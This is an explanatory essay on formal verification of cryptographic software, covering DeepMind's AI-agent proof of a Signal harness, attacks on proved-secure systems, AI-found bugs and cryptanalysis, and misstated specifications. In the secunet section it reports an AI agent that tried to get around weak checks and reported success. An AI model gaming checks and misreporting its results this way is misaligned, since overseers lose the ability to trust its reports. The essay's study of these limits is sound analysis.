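- Confidentiality: only the sender and the recipient can read a message.
- Authenticity: a message that appears to come from Alice does come from Alice.
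- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the keys today can't decrypt messages sent earlier.
- Post-compromise security: once the thief has lost access, later messages become secret again.

A conversation begins with a handshake called PQXDH. The recipient's phone may be switched off, so it leaves public keys on Signal's server in advance. The sender's phone combines these with its own keys to compute a secret that the recipient's phone can work out later. This older part of the handshake relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so PQXDH adds a second secret, made by a method that should resist quantum computers, and derives the shared key from both. Someone who records the handshake now and acquires a quantum computer in twenty years could recover the first secret but not the second. Authentication still relies on the older mathematics, as Libnanews' *Signal*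 points out, so PQXDH wouldn't stop an impostor who had a quantum computer at the time of the handshake.

After the handshake, the keys keep changing. In simplified form, each phone holds a chain key. To send a message, the phone feeds the chain key into a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The function produces a key for that message and a new chain key. After using the message key, the phone erases it and the old chain key. A thief who copies the phone's keys after message 6 can compute the keys for message 7 onward, but not those for messages 1 to 6. This protects old messages in recorded encrypted traffic, but not copies still stored on the phone.

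To shut the thief out again, the two phones regularly exchange new public keys and mix the resulting secret into the chain. A thief who no longer has access to the phone can't compute that secret, but one who still controls it can copy the secret. Signal's current scheme, the Triple Ratchet, also mixes in secrets from a quantum-resistant method.

### Earlier proofs about the design

Researchers had been proving properties of this protocol for a decade. In *A formal security analysis of the Signal messaging protocol*, first published in 2016, Cohn-Gordon and colleagues extracted a description of the protocol from the code and analysed the security of its original handshake and key changes. In the same year, the developer of Verifpal, a tool for analysing protocols, studied a similar model with an older tool, ProVerif. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026)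 reports that Verifpal can now analyse such a model too, and that it takes minutes to do so for a conversation of three messages with an attacker who interferes with the traffic.

Signal also commissioned work of this kind while it was changing the protocol. According to *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, by the verification company Cryspen, the company helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH. It then worked with Signal on the new quantum-resistant key changes, from initial design to code.

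Most of these proofs are about the design, and the code may not follow it. For example, a design may require the phone to erase an old chain key after each message, but a programmer may forget to write the line that erases it. The theorems about the design would still be true, but anyone who stole the phone could read earlier messages. One research group tried to solve this problem by writing its own version of the protocol in a restricted form of JavaScript that its tools could analyse, but the resulting proofs did not apply to the code Signal already had.

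Kohli and Chaudhuri, quoted in ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), say that nobody had formally verified the implementation of "a widely deployed protocol like this" before, with or without AI. Without the words "like this", the claim would be too broad, because in 2013 a group including researchers from Microsoft and Inria published miTLS, an implementation of the protocol that secures web connections, with machine-checked proofs of its security. But they designed miTLS so that it could be proved secure, and it never came into wide use, whereas DeepMind worked with code that Signal had written for its own app.

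### From security goals to machine instructions

DeepMind's team first set the scope and wrote instructions for agents with different jobs, such as drafting specifications, proving theorems and coordinating the others. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the later stages.

The agents began by defining the machine in Lean. They described the instructions, registers and memory of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design found in nearly all modern phones, as well as the calls a program can make to the operating system and the way a Linux process runs. The definition of an addition instruction, for example, has to state which register receives the sum and that the sum wraps around if it doesn't fit. None of these definitions were specific to Signal, so other projects could reuse them.

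People and several AI models then translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed each one. Next, agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote proofs at two levels. About 1.2 million lines of Lean show that the protocol's rules deliver the promised security. Another 5.3 million lines show that the binary's machine instructions do what the specification requires. Similarly, seL4's developers proved integrity for a short specification and carried the result down to the code.

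The second part is probably so much longer because more has to be proved about machine code. In the SymCrypt project, the Rust compiler's rules about who may change a piece of data let the translation into Lean ignore memory. A binary doesn't include those rules, so a proof about it has to show that each write goes to the right place and changes nothing else.

Published line counts for the whole proof differ. DeepMind's announcement gives over six million, but the summary attached to it gives "over three million". The technical paper gives about 6.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The 6.5 million figure is the best one to use because it matches the sum of the two parts.

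Finally, the agents audited their own work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. Lean had already checked every proof, but it can't check whether a definition or theorem matches what its author intended. If "the codebase" means all 6.5 million lines, 1% is about 65,000 lines, a lot for a small team to read carefully in a few weeks.

### What the theorem covers

The binary is a small command-line program, called a harness, that the team linked with libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. The result is much narrower than a proof that Signal is safe or that libsignal works exactly as advertised, which is how some coverage described it.

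| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Setting up a session between two people and exchanging messages | Group chats |
| Software | The harness and the parts of libsignal it uses, compiled for AArch64 Linux | The Signal app, the rest of libsignal, and builds for other systems |
| Cryptography | How the protocol combines its cryptographic routines | Key generation, and the low-level routines, which the proof takes on trust |
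| Attackers with ordinary computers | All four promises, under stated assumptions | Leaks through timing or power use |
| Attackers with a future quantum computer | Secrecy of the handshake | Recovery after a theft of keys |

The proof relies on two models of the attacker. A symbolic model treats cryptography as perfect, so only the right key can decrypt a message. The attacker can read, block, replay and forge network traffic but can never guess a key or exploit a weakness in a cipher. A computational model is more realistic because it allows any attack that a computer with limited resources could carry out. Proofs in this model rely on reductions to hard problems. DeepMind used computational proofs for the four promises against ordinary computers. The quantum result is narrower, and it is also weaker evidence because its proof is symbolic.

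Anyone who accepts the theorem has to trust about 26,000 lines of Lean, which contain the security specifications and the description of the processor. That is 1/250 the length of the proof, but about nine times as long as SymCrypt's core specifications. They also have to trust Lean's kernel, and trust that real Arm chips and the Linux kernel behave as described.

The low-level cryptographic routines appear in the proof only as contracts, which state what each routine requires and what it returns. A fault inside one of them, like the FrodoKEM array comparison that reported different arrays as equal, could break its contract without invalidating any step of DeepMind's proof. Sun and colleagues verified this layer in curve25519-dalek. The two results complement each other, but one is a Verus proof about Rust source and the other is a Lean proof about a binary, so combining them would require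 showing that the contracts match.

Leaving out key generation matters because every guarantee depends on keys that an attacker can't guess. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty edit limited the encryption software in Debian, a version of Linux, to 32,768 possible keys of each kind, few enough for an attacker to try them all. A messaging program with the same fault could still satisfy a theorem that assumes its keys can't be guessed.

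Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, adds that the proof did not check for crashes or memory leaks. Someone proving secrecy has little reason to rule out crashes, since a program that has stopped reveals nothing further. But a message that crashes the app could still be a serious attack on somebody who depends on it in an emergency.

The theorem also doesn't cover anything outside the library. An app can encrypt a message correctly and still send a second copy to somebody else, and spyware on the phone can read the screen. *From Specs to Apps* (2026), a study of Signal and WhatsApp models, cites a news report about photographs of a member of Donald Trump's cabinet using a less secure imitation of Signal. Such an imitation could contain an exact copy of the verified code and still leak every message.

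DeepMind's theorem is about one particular binary, a harness that doesn't run on users' phones. ETV Bharat's statement that the researchers proved properties "down to the exact code running on devices" is therefore not quite accurate. Much of the real app's machine code may be the same, but a different compiler version or setting can change the instructions. The 1.2 million lines about the protocol apply more widely, to any app that correctly follows the same version of the rules.

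### Putting two old bugs back

The analysis found no new vulnerabilities. This may be because Signal's code is good. Experts have studied it for years, and Cryspen had worked on its newest part. But a specification that was too weak would have produced the same result, because almost any program could satisfy it.

DeepMind therefore put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into the code, each in an isolated test version. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

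Some reports describe this test differently. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* says the system analysed older versions of Signal and showed that they could not be formally verified. That would be weaker evidence than a proof that they were insecure, since an agent may fail to verify a program either because the program has a hole or because the proof is too hard. A proof of insecurity is conclusive within the model, because the agent has to supply a counterexample, such as a sequence of network messages that reveals the secret, and Lean checks that it works.

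The test shows that the specification isn't empty, because it can distinguish these two faulty programs from the corrected one. The test is much weaker evidence that the specification would catch other faults. The team knew both bugs in advance and could have made sure, deliberately or not, that the specification caught them. In a harder test, outsiders would choose the bugs after the team had finalized the specification, including some the team didn't know about. Two successes are also little evidence of how often the specification catches serious bugs. If it caught only half of them, it would still catch both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time.

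### Four weeks of work and an unknown bill

Kohli and Chaudhuri say that the verification took four weeks and that such work has historically taken expert teams years. Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) reports that DeepMind credits nine main researchers. Even if all nine had worked full time, four weeks would come to 36 person-weeks, or about eight months of one person's work. The four weeks may not include the time spent building AlphaProof Code.

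Tom's Hardware contrasts this with twenty years for seL4 and six for CompCert, but the seL4 figure is in person-years and includes the reusable tools. seL4's theorem also covers nearly every line of a complete kernel, while DeepMind's covers selected properties of a test program. Still, proving that a program meets its specification used to take years of skilled labour, and here it took weeks.

The Signal Foundation's earlier formal verification also helped DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which cites the magazine *Wired*. A new team can start from an existing description of what a protocol should guarantee and an existing proof of its design, but a company with its own undocumented protocol would have neither.

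DeepMind charged Signal nothing and has not disclosed what the computing cost. Costs from other projects allow only a very rough estimate. At 3 cents per line of proof, as in the cheaper curve25519-dalek experiment, 6.5 million lines would cost about $195,000, and at SymCrypt's 40 cents they would cost $2.6 million. Proofs about machine code are often repetitive, so the true cost per line could be lower than either. Without the real figure, nobody outside Google can say whether a hospital-equipment maker or a small software firm could afford a similar proof.

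### Why the specifications took most of the effort

According to the technical paper, "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". AI has therefore reversed the proportions seen in seL4, where the proof took far more work than the specification.

Forward secrecy and recovery show why these specifications are hard to write. A specification can't simply say that only the recipient can read message 50, because a thief who copied the phone's keys just before that message can read it too. It has to list the exceptions. A simplified version might say that message 50 stays secret unless the attacker obtained keys after the last fresh exchange and before the phone erased the key for message 50. Omitting a necessary exception makes the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, while allowing too many makes it too weak to be useful. For example, a theorem with the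 exception "unless the attacker has ever obtained any key" would be easy to prove but wouldn't guarantee recovery.

A specification is harder to write when it has to describe real code. A paper about the protocol can describe an idealised version, but a specification for libsignal has to match what the program does when messages arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. DeepMind's researchers found that writing specifications for real code was also "a stress test for the literature", which suggests that published accounts of the protocol were less exact than a proof requires.

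Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar bottleneck in the company's attempt to formalise the mathematics behind some of its cryptographic protocols. Writing the definitions and theorem statements took more human work than the proofs did. This was partly because people have to read the definitions, and AI models wrote ones that worked but were hard to read. Still, the exercise exposed an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics, where the company had claimed a perfect guarantee for a protocol that provided only a statistical one.

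AI models also helped to draft DeepMind's specifications, so a lot depends on the human review. Swarat Chaudhuri, who co-wrote the announcement, told *Wired* that he doesn't want AI to set the goals as well as write the proofs, which he compared to candidates writing their own exam. The reviewers can prevent this only if they understand the drafts well enough to see what is missing. Noticing that a plausible specification leaves out an attack is harder than reading it and agreeing with it.

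### How much one case can show

DeepMind built the tool, chose the target, wrote the specifications and reported the results. Its parent company also uses the Signal protocol in Google Messages. None of this weakens the proof. As with SymCrypt, outsiders can recheck the published proof but not the reported time, effort and human involvement.

One published success isn't enough to tell how often the method works. Nobody outside the company knows whether the team tried other programs and gave up, or how many parts of libsignal it left out because they were too difficult. The case does show that AI agents can extend a security proof to the machine code of software that wasn't designed for proof. Critics could reasonably have doubted that before November 2026. Chaudhuri himself says there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

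The case also does not show how much work it takes to keep such a proof valid. Signal updates libsignal often, and every new build produces a new binary. A change of compiler could move thousands of instructions even if the source code stays the same, and the agents would have to repair the proofs about them. Signal could check every release if repairs are mostly automatic, but if each one takes another month, the theorem will soon describe a version that nobody uses.

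Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work gave the company greater confidence in its code's privacy guarantees. He knows the code well, but he speaks for the organisation that received the free analysis. The other early reactions came from journalists, bloggers and users of the forum Hacker News, and none was an expert review of the proof. Few specialists can do such a review, and they often know each other. Kohli and Chaudhuri, for instance, sit on the steering committee of a shared Lean library with Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. An independent reviewer would have to read the 26,000 trusted lines and decide whether they describe a real Arm processor and the security that Signal's users expect.

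## Attacks on systems that had been proved secure

People can look for mistakes in the trusted base by reading it, or by paying skilled attackers to attack the finished system. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began paying for such attacks in 2012 under its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme.

### Hackers aboard a helicopter

HACMS researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods, and a red team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles before and after. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers had all the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each test. They were not allowed to touch the vehicle, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

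The Red Team's attacks on the original vehicles succeeded. The team took control of a small quadcopter from its operator in mid-flight. It also broke into the original software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*.

The researchers then replaced the software in three 18-month phases. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that prevents buffer overflows and similar memory errors, and they proved that the quadcopter discards every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The Red Team attacked the rebuilt quadcopter by radio for six weeks but did not break in.

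In the second phase, both aircraft ran seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground station, with the critical software in its own partition. This was the test mentioned earlier, in which the attackers started with full control of a Linux partition and could not break out of it. Linux ran only the camera system. The Red Team destroyed that system, once while the quadcopter was flying, without disturbing the flight. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the Red Team also failed against the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board, and that attackers failed again in a later public challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON.

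The requirements excluded some attacks from the start. They accepted that anyone can jam a radio link, and that an attacker who steals an authorised operator's identity can give any order, including one to crash. The helicopter's flight-control computer also kept an unverified commercial operating system. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the computer running seL4 stood between it and the outside world.

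The Red Team's final report found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaks in isolation in the verified components. This is good evidence that seL4's isolation theorem held on a real aircraft, which the proof alone could not establish because it is about a model. It is weaker evidence of how much the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the researchers added authentication and partitions along with the proofs. Nobody attacked a version with the same design but unverified code. Such a version might also have done much better than the original.

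### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Other researchers have looked for mistakes in verified software without restricting where they looked. John Regehr's group at the University of Utah built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler's result differs from the others, that compiler probably has a bug. By 2011 the group had reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, the verified compiler.

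Six of the CompCert bugs made the compiler produce wrong code without warning. All six were in the front end, the part that reads the C source, which the proof didn't yet cover. In one, a comparison involving −1 gave the wrong answer because the compiler confused signed and unsigned numbers. Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a memory offset, but the description didn't limit the offset's size, so the compiler could produce one that didn't fit. This resembles the mistake in the buffer check with 8-bit arithmetic, but here the next tool in the chain rejected the bad instruction.

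CompCert's developers fixed the front end and extended the proof to cover more of it. Csmith then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no incorrectly compiled programs. Every other compiler had bugs in the middle stages that optimise the program, and Fisher and colleagues note that CompCert had none there. This comparison is unusually close to a controlled experiment because the verified and unverified code did the same job and faced the same tests.

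In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers even when some of them fail. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

In a post to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) quotes Fonseca and colleagues on where the bugs were. Some were in the specifications and some in the auxiliary tools, which include the software that runs the verification. Others were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the protocol to the operating system so that it can send packets and save files. For example, a protocol may correctly wait until data is on disk before confirming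 an order, but if the shim reports success too early, a power cut can still lose the order. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols and found none.

### What the models left out

Those bugs were mostly in code or definitions next to the verified part. In other cases, attackers exploited something missing from the model of the system.

Some small processors, such as those in sensors, can protect a program in an enclave, a region of memory that other software on the chip can't read or change. In 2022, Marton Bognar and colleagues examined two security designs for such processors, Sancus and VRASED, whose developers had published proofs. Böhme (2024) reports in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* that they identified nine assumptions and found a successful attack for each. One assumption was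 that an interrupted enclave can resume only once and cannot restart from the interrupt code. Another was that the hardware always receives the full address when a device accesses memory directly, and a third was that all components use keys of the same length.

Some of these failures can be fixed without changing the theorem. If two components disagree about the length of a key, for example, engineers can correct the implementation. But one of the nine assumptions was that enclave programs never use unprotected memory, which a program may need to exchange data with the rest of the chip. Allowing programs to use it requires a larger model and a new proof.

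The flaw in WPA2, the standard that encrypted most Wi-Fi traffic, was of the second kind. In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake between a phone and a Wi-Fi router keeps the agreed key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker within radio range could still read some of the traffic. The attacker could replay a handshake message to make the phone reinstall the same key, which reset a packet counter. The encryption is secure only if no counter value is used twice with the same key.

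Both proved properties held during the attack, since the attacker never learned the key or impersonated anyone. The proof's model included agreeing on a key but not installing it, so it did not require the key to be installed only once. In 2020, Cas Cremers and colleagues published a model that includes installation and the counters, and proved the patched protocol secure in it.

#### Processors that leak through timing

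Spectre, an attack published in January 2018, exploits how modern processors save time by predicting which way a program will branch and running ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can then measure which data loads quickly and infer what the first program was handling.

seL4's confidentiality theorem did not cover timing, and the developers knew that timing leaks were possible. Spectre was surprising because of how much an attacker could read through such leaks. Böhme therefore goes too far in writing that Spectre violated seL4's confidentiality guarantee and in treating it as an example of a property that nobody knew was needed.

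Spectre also weakens HACL\*'s guarantee against timing attacks. The guarantee covers only the instructions that the program is supposed to execute, but a processor that wrongly guesses which instructions come next briefly executes others.

The HACMS quadcopter had the same problem. Its mission computer used an Arm Cortex-A15, which Arm later listed among the processors vulnerable to Spectre. DARPA describes the Red Team as "mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck in that partition", meaning the Linux one, but someone who knew about Spectre might have been able to read secrets from the critical partition without leaving it. The Red Team's six weeks without success showed that the system withstood the attacks they knew of, but Spectre was not yet public.

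Extending the model to cover timing is difficult because it would have to describe every processor feature that makes speed depend on secrets, and manufacturers keep adding them, often without documenting the details. One approach is a contract that lists everything the hardware may reveal, so that software proofs can rely on it and chip designers can be responsible for meeting it. The seL4 group has designed a defence called time protection, which separates or clears the shared parts of the processor when the kernel switches between programs. In 2023, researchers from the group published a formal model of how an operating system could enforce time protection, but their proof covered an abstract design, not the kernel's code.

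#### Memory that changes by itself

Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness in memory chips. The chips store each bit as an electric charge, in cells packed so closely that rapidly and repeatedly accessing one row can flip bits in the next. An attacker can therefore change memory that belongs to someone else by accessing only memory they are allowed to use.

The proof for the login page showed that each of the three rules preserves the invariant, but a bit flip can turn the lock off without any rule running. seL4's integrity theorem has the same gap because it assumes that memory keeps whatever the kernel last wrote there.

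The seL4 proofs still make that assumption, and most defences against Rowhammer are in hardware. Some chips refresh the rows next to one that is accessed often, and some memory can correct single flipped bits. Researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that get past these defences. A proof could treat bit flips as moves available to the attacker, but the designer would have to state a limit on which bits can flip and how often, because no software could be secure if any bit could flip at any time.

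### AI systems look for the gaps

AI systems can now do much of this attacking. In 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. *Why Lean?* (De Moura, 2026) presented it as code that AI had proved correct. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a Claude agent attacked lean-zip with fuzzers, programs that feed a target many altered inputs and watch for crashes. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Sixteen fuzzers tried 105 million inputs over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

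They did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no proofs, and it used the data size recorded in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous recorded size made the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program tried to create an array of nearly the largest possible size, the runtime added 24 bytes for bookkeeping, the sum wrapped around to a small number, and the program received a buffer far too small for its data. The overflow affected every version of Lean up to then.

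The good result probably comes more from Lean's language rules than from the theorem. The theorem covers data that lean-zip itself compressed, while the fuzzers mostly sent damaged or hostile files. Lean prevents ordinary code from reading past the end of an array, whatever the file contains.

Ordinary zlib faced a similar attack a few months later. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model did in one day what would have taken a skilled researcher weeks, and produced multiple findings, which the security company was disclosing privately. The two tests used different models and tools, so comparing them doesn't fairly measure how much safer lean-zip is, but they do show that finding the unverified parts of a system now takes little effort.

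Proof tools can also be attacked. Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code and found that the compiled version of one text function gave different results from its logical definition. A proof could use both results to derive a contradiction, and so "prove" anything. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses this fault to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. The fault was outside Lean's kernel and affected only proofs that accept the output of compiled code. Such proofs add the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean lists this as an extra axiom when a user checks which axioms a proof depends on. A reader who saw only the tick beside the theorem would have been misled. The Lean team fixed the fault within five days.

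### When a hard problem gets easier

None of these attacks targeted the mathematics of encryption. Proofs about cryptography also assume that certain problems are hard to solve, and in late 2026 AI systems helped make some of those problems easier.

The security of RSA, an early public-key method, depends on how hard it is to find the two prime factors of a very large number. In September, an engineer factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) explains that AI agents helped tune the software, but the factoring method was already known. Keys in current use have at least 2,048 bits and are far harder to factor.

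In the same month, researchers at UC San Diego and Inria described an attack on "textbook" RSA, in which a device applies its private key to any number it receives. The attacker must first collect billions of answers from the device. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the estimated number of operations needed, pending peer review:

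| Key length | Previous estimate | New attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2<sup>80</sup> | 2<sup>65</sup> | 33,000 times |
| 2,048 bits | 2<sup>112</sup> | 2<sup>90</sup> | 4 million times |
| 3,072 bits | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>105</sup> | 8 million times |
| 4,096 bits | 2<sup>144</sup> | 2<sup>119</sup> | 34 million times |

Some privacy services use RSA this way because they have to sign tokens without seeing them, though most websites don't. The usual security proof for such signatures assumes that someone who has obtained many signatures can't produce one more without the key, which is a stronger assumption than that factoring is hard. The new attack makes producing that extra signature much easier without making factoring any easier. It is still infeasible at 2,048 bits, but by a smaller margin than designers thought.

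In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, had improved attacks on 1,024-bit RSA. Older signature schemes add fixed data to a message before signing it, to prevent forgery. The agents found that this data no longer helps if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, says the new attack on 1,024-bit keys is 1,600 times more efficient than the best earlier one. A second method cuts the average computation needed to factor each further key in a batch to one-thirtieth. The report's text describes no break "in seconds", although its title claims one for outdated encryption. It also says that keys of 2,048 bits or more are not threatened.

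A much larger claim is unconfirmed. On 24 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard rumours of a fast factoring algorithm at OpenAI or Anthropic. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later struck out the comment and asked people not to cite it as confirmation, and that neither company has announced such a result.

Anthropic published a paper on 30 November about lattice problems, the mathematics behind the newer cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum attack on some of these problems. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* cites experts who consider the attack far from practical. One of them, Christopher Peikert, said it doesn't improve on known attacks against the standards themselves. Anthropic said it was now somewhat less confident in their long-term security.

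Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to upgrade their encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems in current use, according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports.

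A reduction remains a valid theorem when its hard problem gets easier, but it guarantees less. The loose proof in the earlier example guaranteed only that an attack takes 2<sup>68</sup> operations. If someone found a method for the hard problem that was 1,600 times faster, the guarantee would fall to about 2<sup>57</sup>. Proofs that code computes a scheme correctly are unaffected. Microsoft's proof that SymCrypt computes ML-KEM correctly would still hold if somebody broke ML-KEM, even though the scheme would be insecure.

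Such a failure would also affect every system that relies on the problem, while a bug in one shim layer affects only the product that contains it. Designers can protect against this by combining methods that depend on different problems, as Signal's handshake does, and by making algorithms quick to replace. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the ability to replace algorithms quickly among the NSA's requests. AI provers make replacement easier for verified software, since the SymCrypt agents wrote and verified another algorithm in only about a week. AI provers can't help where the algorithm is built into hardware that nobody can update.

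### Whether proofs only move the problem

Böhme argues that failures like these are unavoidable. A proof establishes certain properties of a certain model under certain assumptions, so an attacker can succeed by violating an assumption or exploiting details that the model omits. Checking the assumptions doesn't solve the problem, because each check relies on something else that people have to trust. He concludes that we must assume "any sufficiently large software system" has exploitable flaws.

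His examples support the first part of this better than the conclusion. They show that attackers have often found a way around a proof, but not that one always exists. The conclusion is also hard to test, because he doesn't say how large is sufficient, and a system that has survived every attack so far may still fall to a later one.

Defenders of proof reply that it removes whole classes of attack, often the ones attackers use most. By Böhme's own figure, memory errors account for 80 percent of the vulnerabilities attackers exploit. An attacker who can no longer use a buffer overflow may turn to Rowhammer or Spectre, but these usually take more skill and often require running code on the same machine. The bug hunts also support the defenders, since they found no errors in CompCert's optimisation stages or in the verified distributed protocols.

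A proof makes only some of the remaining assumptions explicit, so the defenders are only partly right that it also shows people where to look. seL4's developers had said that their theorem didn't cover timing, and a careful customer could have planned for that. But the WPA2 proof didn't list "the phone installs each key once" as an assumption, because its model had no installation step. Even a written list helps only those who understand it. Böhme cites the case of Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, who needed a week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

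Böhme doesn't want to abandon proofs. He compares security methods to fishing nets, which are useful even though some fish always slip through, and proposes using each successful attack to repair both the system and the method that missed the flaw. This is the counterexample loop from program synthesis, except that it improves the model as well as the design. The loop can be slow when people do the work. Wi-Fi vendors began releasing patches for WPA2 in 2017, but the patched protocol wasn't proved secure until 2020.

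## Proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose a company orders a sorting routine and specifies that the output must be in ascending order for every input list. An AI system supplies a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so the proof takes one line and the proof checker accepts it.

The company could add that the output must be as long as the input, but a program that returns only zeros could still pass. It could also require both lists to contain the same values, but a program that turns 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2 would still pass. The specification rules out such programs only if it requires each value to occur the same number of times in both lists, as in Heiser's example. For plain numbers, exactly one output then satisfies the specification. But if the company sorts customer records by surname, two customers named Smith may still come out in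 either order, so records that were already in date order may lose it.

For each of these draft specifications, there is a program with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Only somebody who knows what the company wants can see that the drafts are too weak.

### Two faults that survived 49,280 proofs

In July 2026, Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet reported a much larger exercise in *The Prover Is the Judge*. AI agents wrote nearly all of 77,700 lines of code, mostly in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The code includes encryption routines, programs for the secure-connection protocols TLS, SSH and IKEv2, and a messaging client. SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, turns claims about the code into small logical statements called proof obligations. All 49,280 obligations were proved, and Philipp also ran 1,600 tests.

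For most modules, the proofs establish only that the program has no runtime errors, such as integer overflows or reads past the end of an array. GNATprove proved functional correctness for some simpler parts, such as hash functions and the AES cipher, but not for any of the quantum-resistant schemes or any complete protocol.

One fault was in the agent's encoder for FrodoKEM, which hides a message by spreading its bits over 64 numbers. The encoder put two bits in each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme, but the larger versions need three or four. Packing two bits never causes an overflow, so the proofs succeeded. The encoder also passed the official tests for the smallest version and failed only those for the larger versions.

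The other fault was in the agent's implementation of SSH. Once two computers have agreed on a secret *K* and a hash *H* of their handshake, each computes its encryption keys by hashing *K*, *H*, a letter that identifies the key, and a session number, in that order. The agent swapped *H* and the letter. The handshake still worked because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, the standard implementation. Two copies of the agent's program would probably have communicated successfully, since both would have made the same swap.

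Philipp describes the encoder fault as a correct proof of a wrong specification. Strictly speaking, GNATprove had no specification of the encoder's output to check. The proof shows only that the encoder doesn't crash, so "all obligations proved" doesn't mean that its output is correct. The agent also tried to get around weak checks and reported success.

Supervising the work on ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and SSH took about 16 hours, and the model fees were €150. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable FrodoKEM implementation, while this one took roughly six hours of supervision. Philipp's estimate that the method cuts supervision by a factor of 20 to 40 rests on that one comparison, and he calls it illustrative. Two of the three pieces contained the faults above, so the saving would have been worth much less without the test data and OpenSSH to check against.

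### Mathematical problems that software translates

Misstatements also matter in mathematics, where AI systems now attempt large numbers of open problems. AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2026, searches for proofs in Lean. According to The Decoder, it solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

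*h1* (2026), a paper on a competing prover, describes AlphaProof Nexus as letting its agent edit only marked regions of a Lean file. Some regions hold the proof, and others hold values in the statement that the agent must work out, including whether the conjecture is true or false. This stops the agent from rewriting the question, but it doesn't help if the question was wrong from the start.

For every whole number *n* from 1 upwards, there is a prime greater than *n* and no greater than 2*n*. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so a translator who writes "for every natural number *n*" produces a false statement, because no prime lies between 0 and 0. A prover could disprove that statement in one line. Lean would accept the proof, even though it only concerns the case *n* = 0, which the original theorem excludes.

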